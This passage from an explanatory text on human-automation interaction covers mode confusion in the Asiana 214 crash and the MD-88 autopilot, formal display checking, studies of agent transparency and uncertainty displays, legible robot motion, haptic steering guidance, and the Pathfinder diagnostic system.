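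Cox blames an unclear manual, training slides that left out the exception, and a simulator exercise that showed wake-up only when it worked. One instructor had run into the exception himself and taught it to his students, including the pilot of flight 214, but telling the pilot once was evidently not enough.

Under another hidden rule, the autothrottle would have returned to speed mode if both flight directors had been off at the same time with the autopilot disconnected, according to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides from its investigation. The instructor turned off the pilot's flight director but left his own on. The manuals did not describe turning both off and on again as a way to restore speed control, but a crew that did so by habit could have saved the approach without knowing why it worked.

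The Board put the crew's errors first in its statement of cause. Among the contributing factors, it listed the complexity of the automation and how poorly manuals and training described it. Cox points out that, on a clear day with the runway in view, the instructor did not add power until 28 seconds after the airspeed fell below 137 knots. He argues that a crew should correct the flight path first and work out the automation later. That advice helps a pilot who has noticed something wrong, but this crew stopped checking the speed because they thought the autothrottle was controlling it.

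### What pilots know about their modes

Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied this problem in airline pilots in the early 1990s, using surveys and simulator flights. The pilots managed routine flights well, but less common situations revealed gaps in their knowledge of what the automation was doing and would do next. Pilots had often been unaware of these gaps because they had no reason to discover them in ordinary flying.

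Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens later tracked pilots' eye movements in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots looked at the basic flight instruments much more than at the mode display. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, or to notice when the automation changed mode by itself. Sometimes they looked at the new mode's name but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft. A larger or brighter label might help pilots who don't look at the display, but not those who misunderstand what they read.

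Experience seems to fill some of the gaps, though slowly. In a 2012 study that Bramble cited, 60% of the pilots said they did not feel fully comfortable with their understanding of the automation until they had flown passengers for about three months. They estimated they had learned 42% of what they knew about it on the job. Both figures are the pilots' own impressions, and a pilot who feels comfortable may still be wrong, as several of Asiana's instructors were.

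### A formal test for a display

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann (2002) proposed a way to find such problems before anyone flies or drives the machine. An analyst writes down how the machine changes state, what the display shows in each state, how the user thinks the machine works, and which states the user must treat differently to do the task. A program or a person then steps through every possible sequence of events, tracking the machine and the user's model side by side. If any sequence reaches a point where following the user's model would mean doing the wrong thing, the display, the training or the machine needs to change.

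Take an invented lane-centring function in a car. It can be off, steering, or waiting because it has lost sight of the lane markings.

| Machine state | Who steers | If the driver presses the button | If the markings disappear | If the markings return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | driver | changes to Steering | no change | no change |
| Steering | car | changes to Off | changes to Waiting | – |
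| Waiting | driver | changes to Off | – | changes to Steering |

Suppose that the dashboard shows a green icon whenever the function is switched on, both while it is steering and while it is waiting. The driver reasonably concludes that the car steers when the icon is green and that they must steer when it is dark. Starting from Off, the two models run as follows:

| Event | Machine state | Icon | Driver's belief |
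|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Off | dark | "I steer" |
| Driver presses the button | Steering | green | "the car steers" |
| Markings disappear | Waiting | green | "the car steers" |

After two events, neither the driver nor the machine is steering. The driver has to act differently in the Steering and Waiting modes but cannot tell them apart by looking at the icon. Practice would not help, because the display does not show which mode the machine is in.

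If the icon were also dark in Waiting, the driver would always be right about who is steering. But Off and Waiting would then look the same, and the button does opposite things in them. A driver who pressed it in Waiting, hoping to get the steering back, would cancel the function instead. A driver who thought the function was off would be surprised when the markings returned and the wheel started to turn. The display needs a third signal, such as a grey icon, and the driver needs to know what it means. An engineer could instead remove Waiting and have the function switch off when the markings disappear. Two signals would then be enough, but the driver would have to press the button after every gap in the markings.

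A display can pass this test and still fail in use, because the test assumes that the user reads the display after every change. On flight 214, the display distinguished the two states with different words, SPD and HOLD, in plain view. The mismatch was in the pilot's model, which did not include a state where the autothrottle was on but would let the speed fall. An analyst could have found this by building the user's model from Asiana's training slides, which did not mention the exception.

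### A fault found in simulation and again by computer

Rushby applied a closely related method to a problem in the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner. The problem came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. Crews missed their altitude in five cases. In one of them, air traffic control had cleared the aircraft to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed the autopilot's "capture" function to level off there. Near the target, the autopilot switched to a levelling-off mode and disarmed capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to climb faster.

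The wheel cancelled the levelling-off mode, and capture was no longer armed, so the aircraft had no altitude at which to stop climbing. It climbed through 5,000 feet while the captain remarked, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." Capture had armed and then disarmed. The only sign was that one small window on the mode display had gone blank, and no pilot could have read and acted on that in a tenth of a second.

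Rushby described the autopilot with two variables, the mode that controlled the climb and whether capture was armed. He gave the pilot's mental model only one variable. In that model, capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot disarms it. The aircraft will level off if capture is armed or the levelling-off mode is active, and the two models agree if the pilot expects it to level off in those cases and no others.

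A program called Murφ then tried every order of events, a kind of exhaustive search loosely known as model checking. In 0.24 seconds, it found a sequence that broke the agreement: the pilot arms capture, the aircraft gets near the altitude, and the pilot selects a new rate of climb. This was the fault from the simulator, so the result confirmed the method could find a real problem, but not a new one.

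Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had examined the same problem by hand and suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft was holding the target altitude. When Rushby made that change, Murφ found that a pilot who pressed the "altitude hold" button on the way up would now disarm capture without expecting to. After he reversed that part of the change, Murφ found that pressing the capture button again during levelling-off disarmed capture even though the aircraft still levelled off. Rushby then made the capture button inactive during levelling-off. The program searched all seven possible states and found no remaining mismatch.

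Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that could reverse the pilot's belief about capture at any time. This caused many mismatches. He then added a light that was on exactly when capture was armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. The pilot could then always predict the action's result correctly. The light works only if the pilot looks at it, and the eye-tracking experiment found that step unreliable.

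Rushby did not know how closely his rules matched the real autopilot, so the two later problems are faults in a proposed design, not proven faults in an aircraft. The method's advantage is that it covers every sequence, including ones test pilots would never try. It does not account for whether the pilot is tired or looking elsewhere.

### Cars

In a car with lane-centring, the effect of twisting the steering wheel depends on whether the function is on. A twist turns the car when lane-centring is off. When it is on, a light twist signals that the driver's hands are on the wheel, and a stronger one usually switches the function off. The Tesla driver quoted earlier struggled to twist the wheel hard enough for Autopilot to detect hands on it, but not so hard that it switched off.

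A driver who switches off the steering by accident may not notice at once. On a straight road the car keeps its lane for a few seconds whoever is steering, and in some cars the speed control stays on, so the car still feels automated. Similarly, on Flight 214 the airspeed was meant to be falling for the first 40 seconds in HOLD, so the crew saw what they would have seen if the autothrottle had been working.

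In cars that offer more than one level of automation, drivers can also mistake one level for another. The seat, the wheel and the view are the same at level 2, where the driver must watch the road, as at level 3, where the driver may look away. A driver who mistakes level 2 for level 3 leaves the car unsupervised, which is more dangerous than watching the road unnecessarily at level 3. The car should therefore signal a change down from level 3 much more strongly than a change up to it.

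### Remedies

Removing a confusing mode or transition is the best-supported remedy. It works even when the person isn't looking at the display, and an analyst can search every state of a model to confirm that the mismatch between the machine's behavior and the person's expectations is gone. The NTSB also called for a simpler autoflight design after the crash of Asiana flight 214. But removing a mode can take away a useful function, such as the autothrottle's HOLD mode, and simplifying a design can introduce new surprises, as the first repair to the MD-88 model did.

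A designer who needs to keep a mode can sometimes make it last only while the person holds a control. The interface designer Jef Raskin called this a "quasimode" and recommended it over ordinary modes. People rarely forget that Shift is on because, unlike Caps Lock, it works only while they hold it down. Quasimodes suit brief actions but not long ones, such as running an autopilot for ten hours.

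There is little evidence that a visual label alone is enough to announce a mode change. Flight 214 had a coloured word with a box around it in front of each pilot, and the eye-tracking results suggest that this crew was not unusual in missing it. Asiana's procedures also required pilots to call out mode selections. Earlier in the approach, the instructor had called out a change to vertical speed mode and the pilot had responded, but nobody called out flight level change. The NTSB thought the instructor probably missed it partly for that reason and partly because he was paying attention to the flaps. Callouts depend on people remembering to make them, and people are most likely to forget when they are busiest.

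In a simulator experiment, Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter used vibrations on the wrist to signal unexpected mode changes. Pilots detected more of the changes, and detected them faster, with the vibrations than with the visual display alone. This is direct evidence that touch can help pilots notice mode changes, but in the simulator the vibrations were new to them and always meant something.

Natural touch cues are less dependable. The 777's thrust levers move with the autothrottle, but none of the three pilots could remember where the levers had been in the last minutes. A pilot must also pull harder on the control column as an aircraft slows. Bramble said the pilot was already pulling with 15 to 20 pounds of force at the correct speed because he had not trimmed the aircraft to relieve it, so a rise to 22 or 23 was hard to feel.

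If a car or aircraft made a sound at every mode change, people would soon ignore it, as they do other frequent alarms. Designers can use Degani and Heymann's analysis to choose which changes need an alert. In the lane-centring example, the change from Steering to Waiting needs a sound or vibration because the driver has to start steering. A change that leaves the driver's job the same can be shown silently with a different icon.

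The machine can also warn about the result of mode confusion, whatever caused the confusion. Flight 214 had a low-airspeed alert, but its designers had intended it for cruising flight, and it sounded only 11 seconds before impact. The instructor added power about four seconds later, though the alert may not have prompted him, because he had already seen that the speed was low. NTSB tests indicated that a climb begun when the alert sounded would probably have cleared the seawall, with no time to spare. The Board recommended an alert for the landing approach that takes account of speed, height and how long the engines need to respond. It would have warned the crew even if they still believed that the autothrottle was in control.

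## Showing what the machine will do next and how sure it is

The landing alert that the NTSB recommended after the crash of flight 214 would have relied on a prediction. A machine can also share its predictions long before an emergency and show how reliable they are. A display can show the most detail, but only to someone who looks at it. A robot can show where it is going by how it moves, and a car can guide its driver through forces in the steering wheel.

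### Three levels on one screen

In this field, transparency is the degree to which a machine shows its present activity, reasons, predicted results and uncertainty. In a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, sorted this information into three levels, modelled on Endsley's levels of situation awareness. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account. Level 3 covers what it predicts will happen, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how uncertain those predictions are. ("Agent" here means any software that plans or acts with some independence. This work came before AI agents built on language models.)

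Endsley's levels build on one another, but a display can leave one out. Chen and colleagues point out that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome. On flight 006, such a display might have shown "wheel at left limit, aircraft will roll right".

One of their examples is a planning aid for a person who supervises several unmanned vehicles. The operator calls up a "play", a ready-made template for a manoeuvre, or the software suggests one. The software then works out which vehicles to send and by what route. The table describes one screen for such an aid, which combines several of the display ideas Chen and colleagues collected.

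| Level | On the screen | What the operator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A map with the proposed route as a dashed line, which turns solid when the operator confirms it. Each vehicle's fuel, speed and altitude. | Which vehicle will go where |
| 2 | Larger icons for vehicles that would arrive sooner, and fainter icons for vehicles that lack the right equipment. Blocks of colour for the fuel that each plan uses, with a red line where refuelling is due. | Why the software chose this vehicle |
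| 3 | A timeline of when each vehicle will finish. The probability of success. Wider margins around a route that the vehicle may not follow exactly. | Whether the plan will work in time, and how far to rely on it |

If the nearest vehicle has no suitable camera, its icon is large but faint, while the icon of the vehicle the software chose is smaller but solid. The operator can see at a glance why the software didn't choose the nearest one, without opening a menu for each vehicle and remembering its contents.

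A more transparent display should sometimes make people trust a machine less. If the screen shows that the software planned a route from an old weather report, the operator has a good reason to reject the route. Chen and colleagues therefore aim for calibrated trust, where people accept the machine's advice when it is right and override it when it is wrong, both of which experimenters can count.

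### An experiment with bad advice

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested levels of agent transparency with people who acted as operators of a group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a simulated agent recommended a main plan and a backup. Participants completed three blocks of eight missions, and each block had a different level of transparency. In three of the eight missions, the agent's recommendation was wrong because the agent lacked information, such as new intelligence or what the commander wanted.

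*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, describes the three displays and how often people accepted the agent's advice when it was right. The 76% in the first row is inferred from her account.

| Display | What it added | Correct advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | The proposed vehicles and their task | 76% |
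| Plan and reasons | A text box, and a wheel-shaped diagram whose wedges showed factors such as speed and coverage | 87% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | See-through wedges and icons for uncertain items, and sentences such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" | 89% |

People accepted 11 more of every 100 good recommendations when the display gave reasons, and only two more when it added uncertainty information. But *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), an overview that Chen co-wrote, reports that participants' trust was best calibrated with the full display, counting both the good plans they accepted and the bad ones they rejected. So the uncertainty information probably mainly helped people reject bad plans. That makes sense, since a sentence about fog gives people a reason to check a plan but little reason to accept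 it.

Participants did not take longer to decide with the fuller displays, and their workload did not rise. This was surprising because earlier research had found that transparency improved performance but slowed decisions and increased workload. In one study the overview cites, by Tove Helldin and colleagues, people classified targets more accurately when they could see how accurate the sensors were, but they took longer and worked harder.

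The participants were college students, and the agent was wrong in more than a third of the missions. People who see errors that often have good reason to read the agent's explanations. An operator whose planner makes one mistake a month may stop reading them, much as pilots seldom checked a mode display that usually showed what they expected.

In a follow-up with a slightly different screen, Stowers and colleagues separated predictions from uncertainty. People again performed best with everything on the display, but this time they took significantly longer to decide. They also found the screen less usable when it included uncertainty. Bhaskara notes that an early account of this study did not report whether the differences in how often people accepted good advice were statistically significant.

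### When more information stops helping

Adding detail can also undo the benefit of the information already shown. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes two experiments in which people guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while busy with other tasks. Software called RoboLeader recommended route changes. Some participants saw only the recommendation, some also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and some saw the reason and how old that information was, such as one hour.

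In the first experiment, participants knew little about the alternative route. Those who saw a reason chose better routes and followed bad recommendations less often. Those who also saw the age of the report did about as badly as those who saw no reason, yet they reported more trust in the software than those who saw only the reason. Fog reported an hour ago may have cleared or spread, and participants had to work out which while doing several other things.

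In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes. The reasons no longer helped participants in general, and seemed to harm the performance of those who had described themselves as prone to complacency.

Another project in the overview used a robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. When the display included the robot's predictions, people understood its reasoning better and were better at saying what would happen to it next. Showing uncertainty as well brought no further benefit. People's workload was the same with every version of the display.

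Chen co-wrote several of these studies, and her model guided the design of the screens, so results from other groups are especially useful. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments on the control of nuclear power plants. Operators benefited when the display showed what the automation was doing to individual components of the plant, but the benefits did not reappear in the third experiment, where the automation carried out steps of a procedure for them. Skraaning and Jamieson warn designers not to assume that transparency helps with automation that behaves like an agent. A single failure to replicate is weak evidence that the benefit doesn't exist, but this one involved the kind of automation that Chen's model is meant for.

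van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed experiments from safety-critical fields and were more optimistic. They found a promising overall effect on situation awareness and performance, without extra workload, when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it. Results still varied with the task, the type of agent, and how well designers had built the information into the display that people were already using.

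Later experiments help explain the variation. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), extra information improved performance only when a recommendation came with it. A recommendation gives people one specific plan to check against the information. Without one, they have more to read and still have to develop a plan themselves.

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice about which unmanned vehicle to send. A more transparent display made their decisions more accurate, but it did not protect them from the effects of the shorter deadline. Twelve seconds is not long to read the reasons and compare several vehicles.

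Telling people to be careful does not seem to be a substitute for making the display more transparent. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* reports an experiment in which some participants saw a message whenever their trust was inappropriate, telling them to take their time and check the display. The message did not improve their accuracy, but a more transparent display did.

*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) found that transparency led people to check the automation less and decide faster, and counts this as a benefit. That is fair if the display already shows what they would have checked. If the display is wrong in the same way as the advice, people who skip the check lose their chance to catch the mistake. In the same experiment, people checked more and became better at rejecting bad advice when the stakes were high.

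### How to display uncertainty

People interpret probabilities poorly, particularly extreme ones. Chen and colleagues give the example of a chance of success that rises from 95% to 99%. The change looks slight, but it raises the odds of success from 19:1 to 99:1 and cuts failures from five in 100 to one in 100. They suggest using ranges or graphics in place of bare percentages, and giving special training to people who have to act on extreme values. They acknowledge that researchers have not settled on a best method.

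One recommendation for military displays is to present the chance of success, because people who are thinking about a loss tend to gamble to avoid it. This could backfire in a display meant to make people cautious, since "95% likely to succeed" sounds like a reason to carry on, while "fails one time in 20" sounds like a reason to check. Either choice of wording influences the decision.

A confidence display is most useful when it changes with the situation. For example, a planner might give 100 pieces of advice, 80 in clear weather, where it is right 95% of the time, and 20 in fog, where it is right 60% of the time. It makes four mistakes in clear weather and eight in fog. The operator has time to check 20 pieces of advice. If the operator knows only that the planner is right 88% of the time overall and picks 20 at random, they can expect to find 2.4 of the 12 mistakes. If the display shows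 low confidence in fog, the operator can check those 20 cases and find eight.

Rovira and colleagues, whose work Chen's report describes, marked each source of information behind the automation's advice as reliable (green), partly reliable (yellow) or unreliable (red). When the task became demanding, performance fell less among people who had these colours than among people who used the same automation without them. Colours for each source also show the operator what to check, unlike a single percentage for the whole plan.

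This may be why confidence estimates on their own have done poorly. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, gave people an imperfect aid for avoiding ship collisions in a simplified simulation. When the experimenters explained beforehand which features of the situation the aid used, people followed its advice more and performed better. In another experiment, showing a confidence estimate beside each recommendation brought no benefit.

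### Cars that show their confidence

Drivers use information about a car's confidence more simply than mission planners do, mainly to decide whether to pay attention and get ready to steer. Helldin and colleagues tested this in *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving* (2013). Swedish drivers sat in a simulated car that drove itself through snow, and only one of the two groups had a continuous display of how well the car could cope with the conditions.

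Drivers with the display took control faster when they needed to, although they had spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less, which Helldin and colleagues took as a sign of better-calibrated trust, since the car was having trouble in the snow. The result can also be read as drivers shifting some of their reliance from the car to the display, which works as long as the level it shows drops before the car fails.

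In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (2013), Johannes Beller, Matthias Heesen and Mark Vollrath tested a symbol that appeared when the automation was uncertain. Compared with drivers who didn't have the symbol, those who did kept a larger margin before a collision when the automation failed, and they trusted the car more. Trust rose in this experiment and fell in the other, though drivers responded better in both. People may trust a machine more because it shows its limits, or less because they have learned that it has some, so a trust questionnaire alone will not show whether the display made them safer.

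A later simulator study by Kunze and colleagues (2019), *Automation transparency*, displayed the car's uncertainty as a stylised heartbeat with a number. Drivers adjusted how often they looked up to match it, and they took over more safely. But the display increased their workload and interfered with the visual search task they were doing at the same time. Drivers had to keep looking at it to know whether they could look away from the road, which removes some of the benefit of a self-driving car. A sound or vibration when the car's confidence drops might demand less visual attention.

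A simulator's programmers know when the automation will fail and can make the display warn of it. A real car has to estimate its own uncertainty, and it can only do so for problems it is equipped to detect. The car in the Volvo experiment could detect the lane and the car in front well, so a display based on those would probably have shown high confidence all the way to the garbage bag, giving the driver one more reason to expect the car to brake.

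### Predictable and legible motion

Some people who used the assistive arm in the study by Javdani and colleagues fought its movements, partly because they could not tell where it was going. A screen might have helped, but they were already watching the arm. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013), Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa studied how a robot's path can reveal its goal.

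People tend to confuse predictable motion with legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who does not know the goal can work it out early. A robot that reaches straight for a cup moves predictably, but if another cup is close by, an observer may not be able to tell which one it is reaching for until its hand has almost arrived.

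To measure legibility, they use the kind of noisily rational Bayesian observer that a robot uses to infer a person's goal, with the roles reversed. At each moment, the observer assigns a probability to the robot's true goal. Legibility is the average of that probability over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part:

legibility = sum of (T − t) × P(true goal, given the path so far) / sum of (T − t)

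T is the duration of the movement and t is the time since it began. (The original uses an integral over continuous time, and the sum is an approximation.)

Take a robot hand that starts 40 cm short of a line on which two cups stand, a red one 10 cm to the left and a blue one 10 cm to the right. The hand is heading for the red cup and will reach it in four seconds. Since the cups are equally far from the start, the probability that the observer assigns to the red cup depends only on how much closer the hand now is to it. With an invented value of 0.3 for the observer's sensitivity to each centimetre, the formula is:

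P(red) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3 × (distance to blue − distance to red)))

One path goes straight to the red cup. The other swings 15 cm to the left in the first second, continues forward, and comes back in at the end.

| Time | Straight path | P(red) | Curved path | P(red) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 2.5 cm left, 10 cm forward | 62% | 15 cm left, 10 cm forward | 93% |
| 2 s | 5 cm left, 20 cm forward | 79% | 15 cm left, 20 cm forward | 97% |
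| 3 s | 7.5 cm left, 30 cm forward | 95% | 15 cm left, 30 cm forward | 99% |

The weights for these three moments are 3, 2 and 1, and the weight at four seconds is zero. The score is (3 × 0.62 + 2 × 0.79 + 1 × 0.95) / 6, or 0.73, for the straight path and 0.95 for the curved path. An observer who needs to be 90% sure before acting could respond within a second of the start of the curved movement, but would have to wait more than two seconds with the straight one.

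The curved path is less predictable, however. It is about 49 cm long, compared with 41 cm for the straight path. Under the same model, someone who already knew the robot was going for the red cup would consider the straight path about 11 times as likely as the curved one (exp(0.3 × 8) ≈ 11). The extra swing to the left would look odd to them, or like the start of a mistake.

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa tested the distinction with videos in which a person, a robot and a moving dot each went for one of two targets. When viewers knew the target in advance, the direct movement was closer to what they expected. When they didn't know it and had to stop the video as soon as they felt sure, they identified the target correctly sooner from the exaggerated movement. This supports the claim that the two qualities can conflict. But the viewers had only two targets to choose between and nothing else to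 do, which is close to the easiest case for reading a robot's movements.

Too much exaggeration can also mislead people, which the score doesn't capture. If the hand swung half a metre to the left, the formula would still rate the red cup as the most likely goal, much as the software in the earlier example did when the person wanted a napkin. But a real observer would start to think the robot was going for something else on the table. In later work, Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limited how far a legible path could depart from the expected one.

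Whether a robot should move legibly or predictably depends on what the person already knows. Someone who has just told the robot to fetch the red cup gains little from a path that makes its goal clear early, but someone about to reach for one of the cups needs to know early which one to leave alone. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan and colleagues had people work on a task alongside a robot arm, and the work went more smoothly with legible motion than with predictable motion. Motion planned only to reach the goal without hitting anything made it harder for people to coordinate with the robot. A collaborator could still miss the signal if they were looking elsewhere or sat where the arm's sideways movement was hard to see.

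### Guidance through the steering wheel

Two people carrying a table do not need to announce every turn, because each can feel the other's push through the table. Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues (2019) use this as an everyday example of shared control in *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear*. In their view, one mark of good cooperation between people and machines is that each side can predict the other's intentions. In haptic shared control, a person and a machine similarly exchange forces through a control that they both move.

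In a car, a motor adds a guiding torque to the steering wheel. In its simplest form, the torque acts like a spring that pulls the wheel toward the angle the car has calculated:

guiding torque = K × (car's target angle − actual angle)

K is the strength of the guidance. The driver's arms also act roughly like a spring, with a stiffness D, that pulls toward the angle the driver wants. Leaving out the forces from the road, the wheel comes to rest where the two pulls balance:

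wheel angle = (D × driver's angle + K × car's angle) / (D + K)

This is the blending rule from assistive robot arms, with α = K / (D + K), except that the driver can feel the disagreement and change the balance by tensing their arms, which raises D.

In an invented example, a driver turns the wheel 10 degrees to the left to avoid a pothole while the car pushes back to keep it straight. The driver's arms have a stiffness of 0.3 newton-metres per degree.

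| Strength of guidance (K) | Where the wheel settles | Torque the driver needs to hold 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.5° | 1 newton-metre |
| 0.3 | 5° | 3 newton-metres |
| 1.2 | 2° | 12 newton-metres |

With weak guidance, the driver feels a slight pull that serves as a suggestion, but still gets most of the turn they wanted. The car mostly determines the turn when guidance is strong, unless the driver resists.

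Flemisch, Canpolat and colleagues (2017), in *Shared and cooperative control of ground and air vehicles*, describe a design, inspired by how a rider guides a trained horse, that lets people choose between such settings. With a "tight rein", the driver steers and the car offers suggestions through the wheel. With a "loose rein", the car does most of the driving, but the driver stays connected to it through the control and starts the manoeuvres. Other designers apply force only where there is danger. For a remotely piloted aircraft, for example, software can push back harder on the control stick as the pilot steers toward an obstacle, which helps a pilot who is already watching several screens.

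Force also carries information from the person to the machine. *Consideration of communication in human–machine interaction for cooperative trajectory planning* explains that the driver feels the torque while the car measures the resulting steering angle. If the driver keeps pushing toward the next lane, the software can treat this as a sign that they want to change lanes, and it can reduce K in response. Flemisch and colleagues (2017) report that one group of researchers adjusted K this way to move smoothly from lane-keeping assistance to a manual lane change.

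In *Sharing Control With Haptics* (2012), Mark Mulder, David Abbink and Erwin Boer tested haptic guidance on people driving through curves in a simulator. Drivers made fewer steering corrections with the guidance than without it, and their largest deviations from the intended path were smaller. The automation on its own stayed even closer to the path, but the driver then only supervised instead of steering. Flemisch and colleagues (2017) also cite a study in which haptic guidance helped tired drivers keep up their steering performance.

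### When the guidance is wrong or stops

A car's software can mistake a repaired strip of road for a lane marking and guide the driver the wrong way. Suppose the software calculates a target 10 degrees to the right on a straight road, and the driver from the pothole example wants to go straight. With K at 0.1, the wheel moves 2.5 degrees before the driver tenses up, and straightening it takes 1 newton-metre. With K at 1.2, the wheel moves 8 degrees and straightening it takes 12 newton-metres.

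The
effect of the guidance depends as much on the driver's condition as on the setting. If a tired driver holds the wheel loosely, with a stiffness of 0.1 instead of 0.3, even the weak guidance moves the wheel 5 degrees. So the guidance has the most influence over tired drivers, who are also the least likely to notice when it's wrong. An engineer who sets K high to help these drivers stay in their lane also makes the guidance's errors harder for them to correct.

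Guidance can also disappear, for example when the camera can no longer detect the lane. Sebastiaan Petermeijer, David Abbink and Joost de Winter tested the effect of losing guidance in *Should Drivers Be Operating Within an Automation-Free Bandwidth?* (2015). In a simulator, people drove with continuous guidance, with guidance that began only when the car strayed too far from the middle of the lane, and with none. Near the end of each drive, the experimenters switched the guidance off without warning.

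Both kinds of guidance prevented large errors. Continuous guidance kept the car closer to the middle of the lane, and drivers were more satisfied with it than with the simplest form of occasional guidance. But when continuous guidance stopped, drivers in the simulator steered worse for a short time, apparently because they had come to rely on it. This did not happen with occasional guidance. The same lapse would be more serious on a motorway bend, where the guidance contributes more of the steering.

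The same thing happened on flight 006, on a much larger scale, when disconnecting the autopilot removed its correction. Flemisch and colleagues (2017) describe a shared mode between automated and manual driving that deals with this by changing the strength of the guidance gradually, so the driver takes up the load as the car gives it up. But this takes time, and a driver whose hands are off the wheel will not feel the change.

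## Explaining the machine's inferences

A driver who feels the steering wheel pull to the left cannot tell from the force alone whether the car has detected a cyclist or misread a repaired strip of road. A message could make the cause clear. "Cyclist ahead on the right" gives the evidence for the car's conclusion, which the driver can check by looking. "Moving left to leave more room" gives the reason for the action, which the driver may think unwise even if there is a cyclist. "Camera partly blocked" gives a limit on what the car can detect and warns the driver that it may have missed other things.

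A driver has no time for all three, so the designer has to choose. The developers of a medical program in the 1980s faced a similar choice, although their users had much more time.

### Pathfinder

Pathfinder was an expert system for diagnosing diseases of the lymph nodes, begun in 1983 by researchers at Stanford University and the University of Southern California. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) explains why pathologists might want such a system by citing a study of almost 9,000 cases of malignant lymphoma, in which specialists had to change general pathologists' diagnoses of certain diseases up to 65% of the time.

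A pathologist using Pathfinder examined a slice of tissue under a microscope and entered what they saw. The program calculated the probability of each of more than 60 diseases and, on request, recommended what to look for next. In one example, the pathologist reports that follicles (round clusters of immune cells) fill more than 90% of the slice, lie back to back and show a marked polarity. Two diseases now lead the list, the early phase of AIDS and florid follicular hyperplasia, a benign overgrowth of follicles. Pathfinder recommends looking for monocytoid cells, another type of immune cell, and justifies this with a bar chart that amounts to the following:

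| Monocytoid cells | Hyperplasia, compared with early AIDS |
|---|---|
| Absent | slightly more likely |
| Present or prominent | much less likely |
| Confluent (running together) | no change |

The chart also gives the cost of looking, which is negligible here. The pathologist finds that the cells are prominent, which leaves early AIDS as the only disease on the list.

A pathologist can see at a glance from the chart why the cells are worth looking for, and can object if the bars contradict what they know. But the explanation covers only the two most likely diseases so that it fits on one small chart. A less likely disease may matter more if it is dangerous. For example, if a pathologist mistakes Hodgkin's disease for a viral infection, the patient goes untreated, and the chance of a cure may fall from 90% to less than 20% before anyone discovers the mistake.

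### Following the physician's own steps

Pathfinder's questions could confuse people even when its calculations were sound. The first version followed a fixed path through a set of rules and asked about features that could not distinguish between the remaining diseases, which frustrated the team's own expert. A later version chose the observation that would most narrow the whole list. But *Update on the Pathfinder Project* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1989) reports that users found this unnatural too, because the program worked with the finest distinctions it could make. Pathologists tended to think about groups of similar diseases first, and preferred to work through subproblems in a particular order.

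The team therefore taught the program to reason about groups of diseases and let the user choose the grouping. Horvitz, Heckerman and colleagues, in *Heuristic Abstraction in the Decision-Theoretic Pathfinder System*, describe the result as following strategic scripts that physicians already know. If a script starts by separating benign diseases from malignant ones, Pathfinder can justify a question by how well it separates the two. The explanation is simpler because the program now chooses its questions this way, so the explanation is also accurate.

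The familiar order is less efficient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient has one of two benign diseases, each with a probability of 45%, or a malignant one, with a probability of 10%. Each observation gives a definite answer. A pathologist who follows the familiar order and asks first whether the disease is malignant needs one observation in 10% of cases and two in the other 90%, an average of 1.9. Asking first about one of the benign diseases requires only one observation in 45% of cases, for an average of 1.55. Over 100 patients, the familiar order takes 35 more observations. That may be acceptable when an observation means another look down the microscope, but not when it means an expensive laboratory test. The familiar order also shows after one observation whether the patient has the malignant disease, an advantage these averages don't reflect.

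The 1989 evaluation tested a different simplification, the assumption that features are independent of one another once the disease is known, and did not measure this drawback. On 53 cases, the team's expert gave the version with this assumption an average of 7.99 out of 10 and the version without it 8.94. The team also estimated the harm from wrong diagnoses in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death. The average was 340 per case with the assumption and 16 without it, but the results varied so much between cases that this difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

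If findings were independent, explanations would be easier, because each finding would carry a fixed weight for or against a disease and the program could list the weights. Heckerman and colleagues show how such a list goes wrong, using the rule that peritonitis, an inflammation of the abdominal lining, is evidence of appendicitis. If the patient also has vaginal bleeding, a ruptured ectopic pregnancy becomes more likely, and that can cause peritonitis by itself. The bleeding therefore makes peritonitis more probable but appendicitis less probable. A program that still cited the peritonitis as a fixed reason to suspect appendicitis would overstate the evidence for it, even if the explanation was easy to follow.

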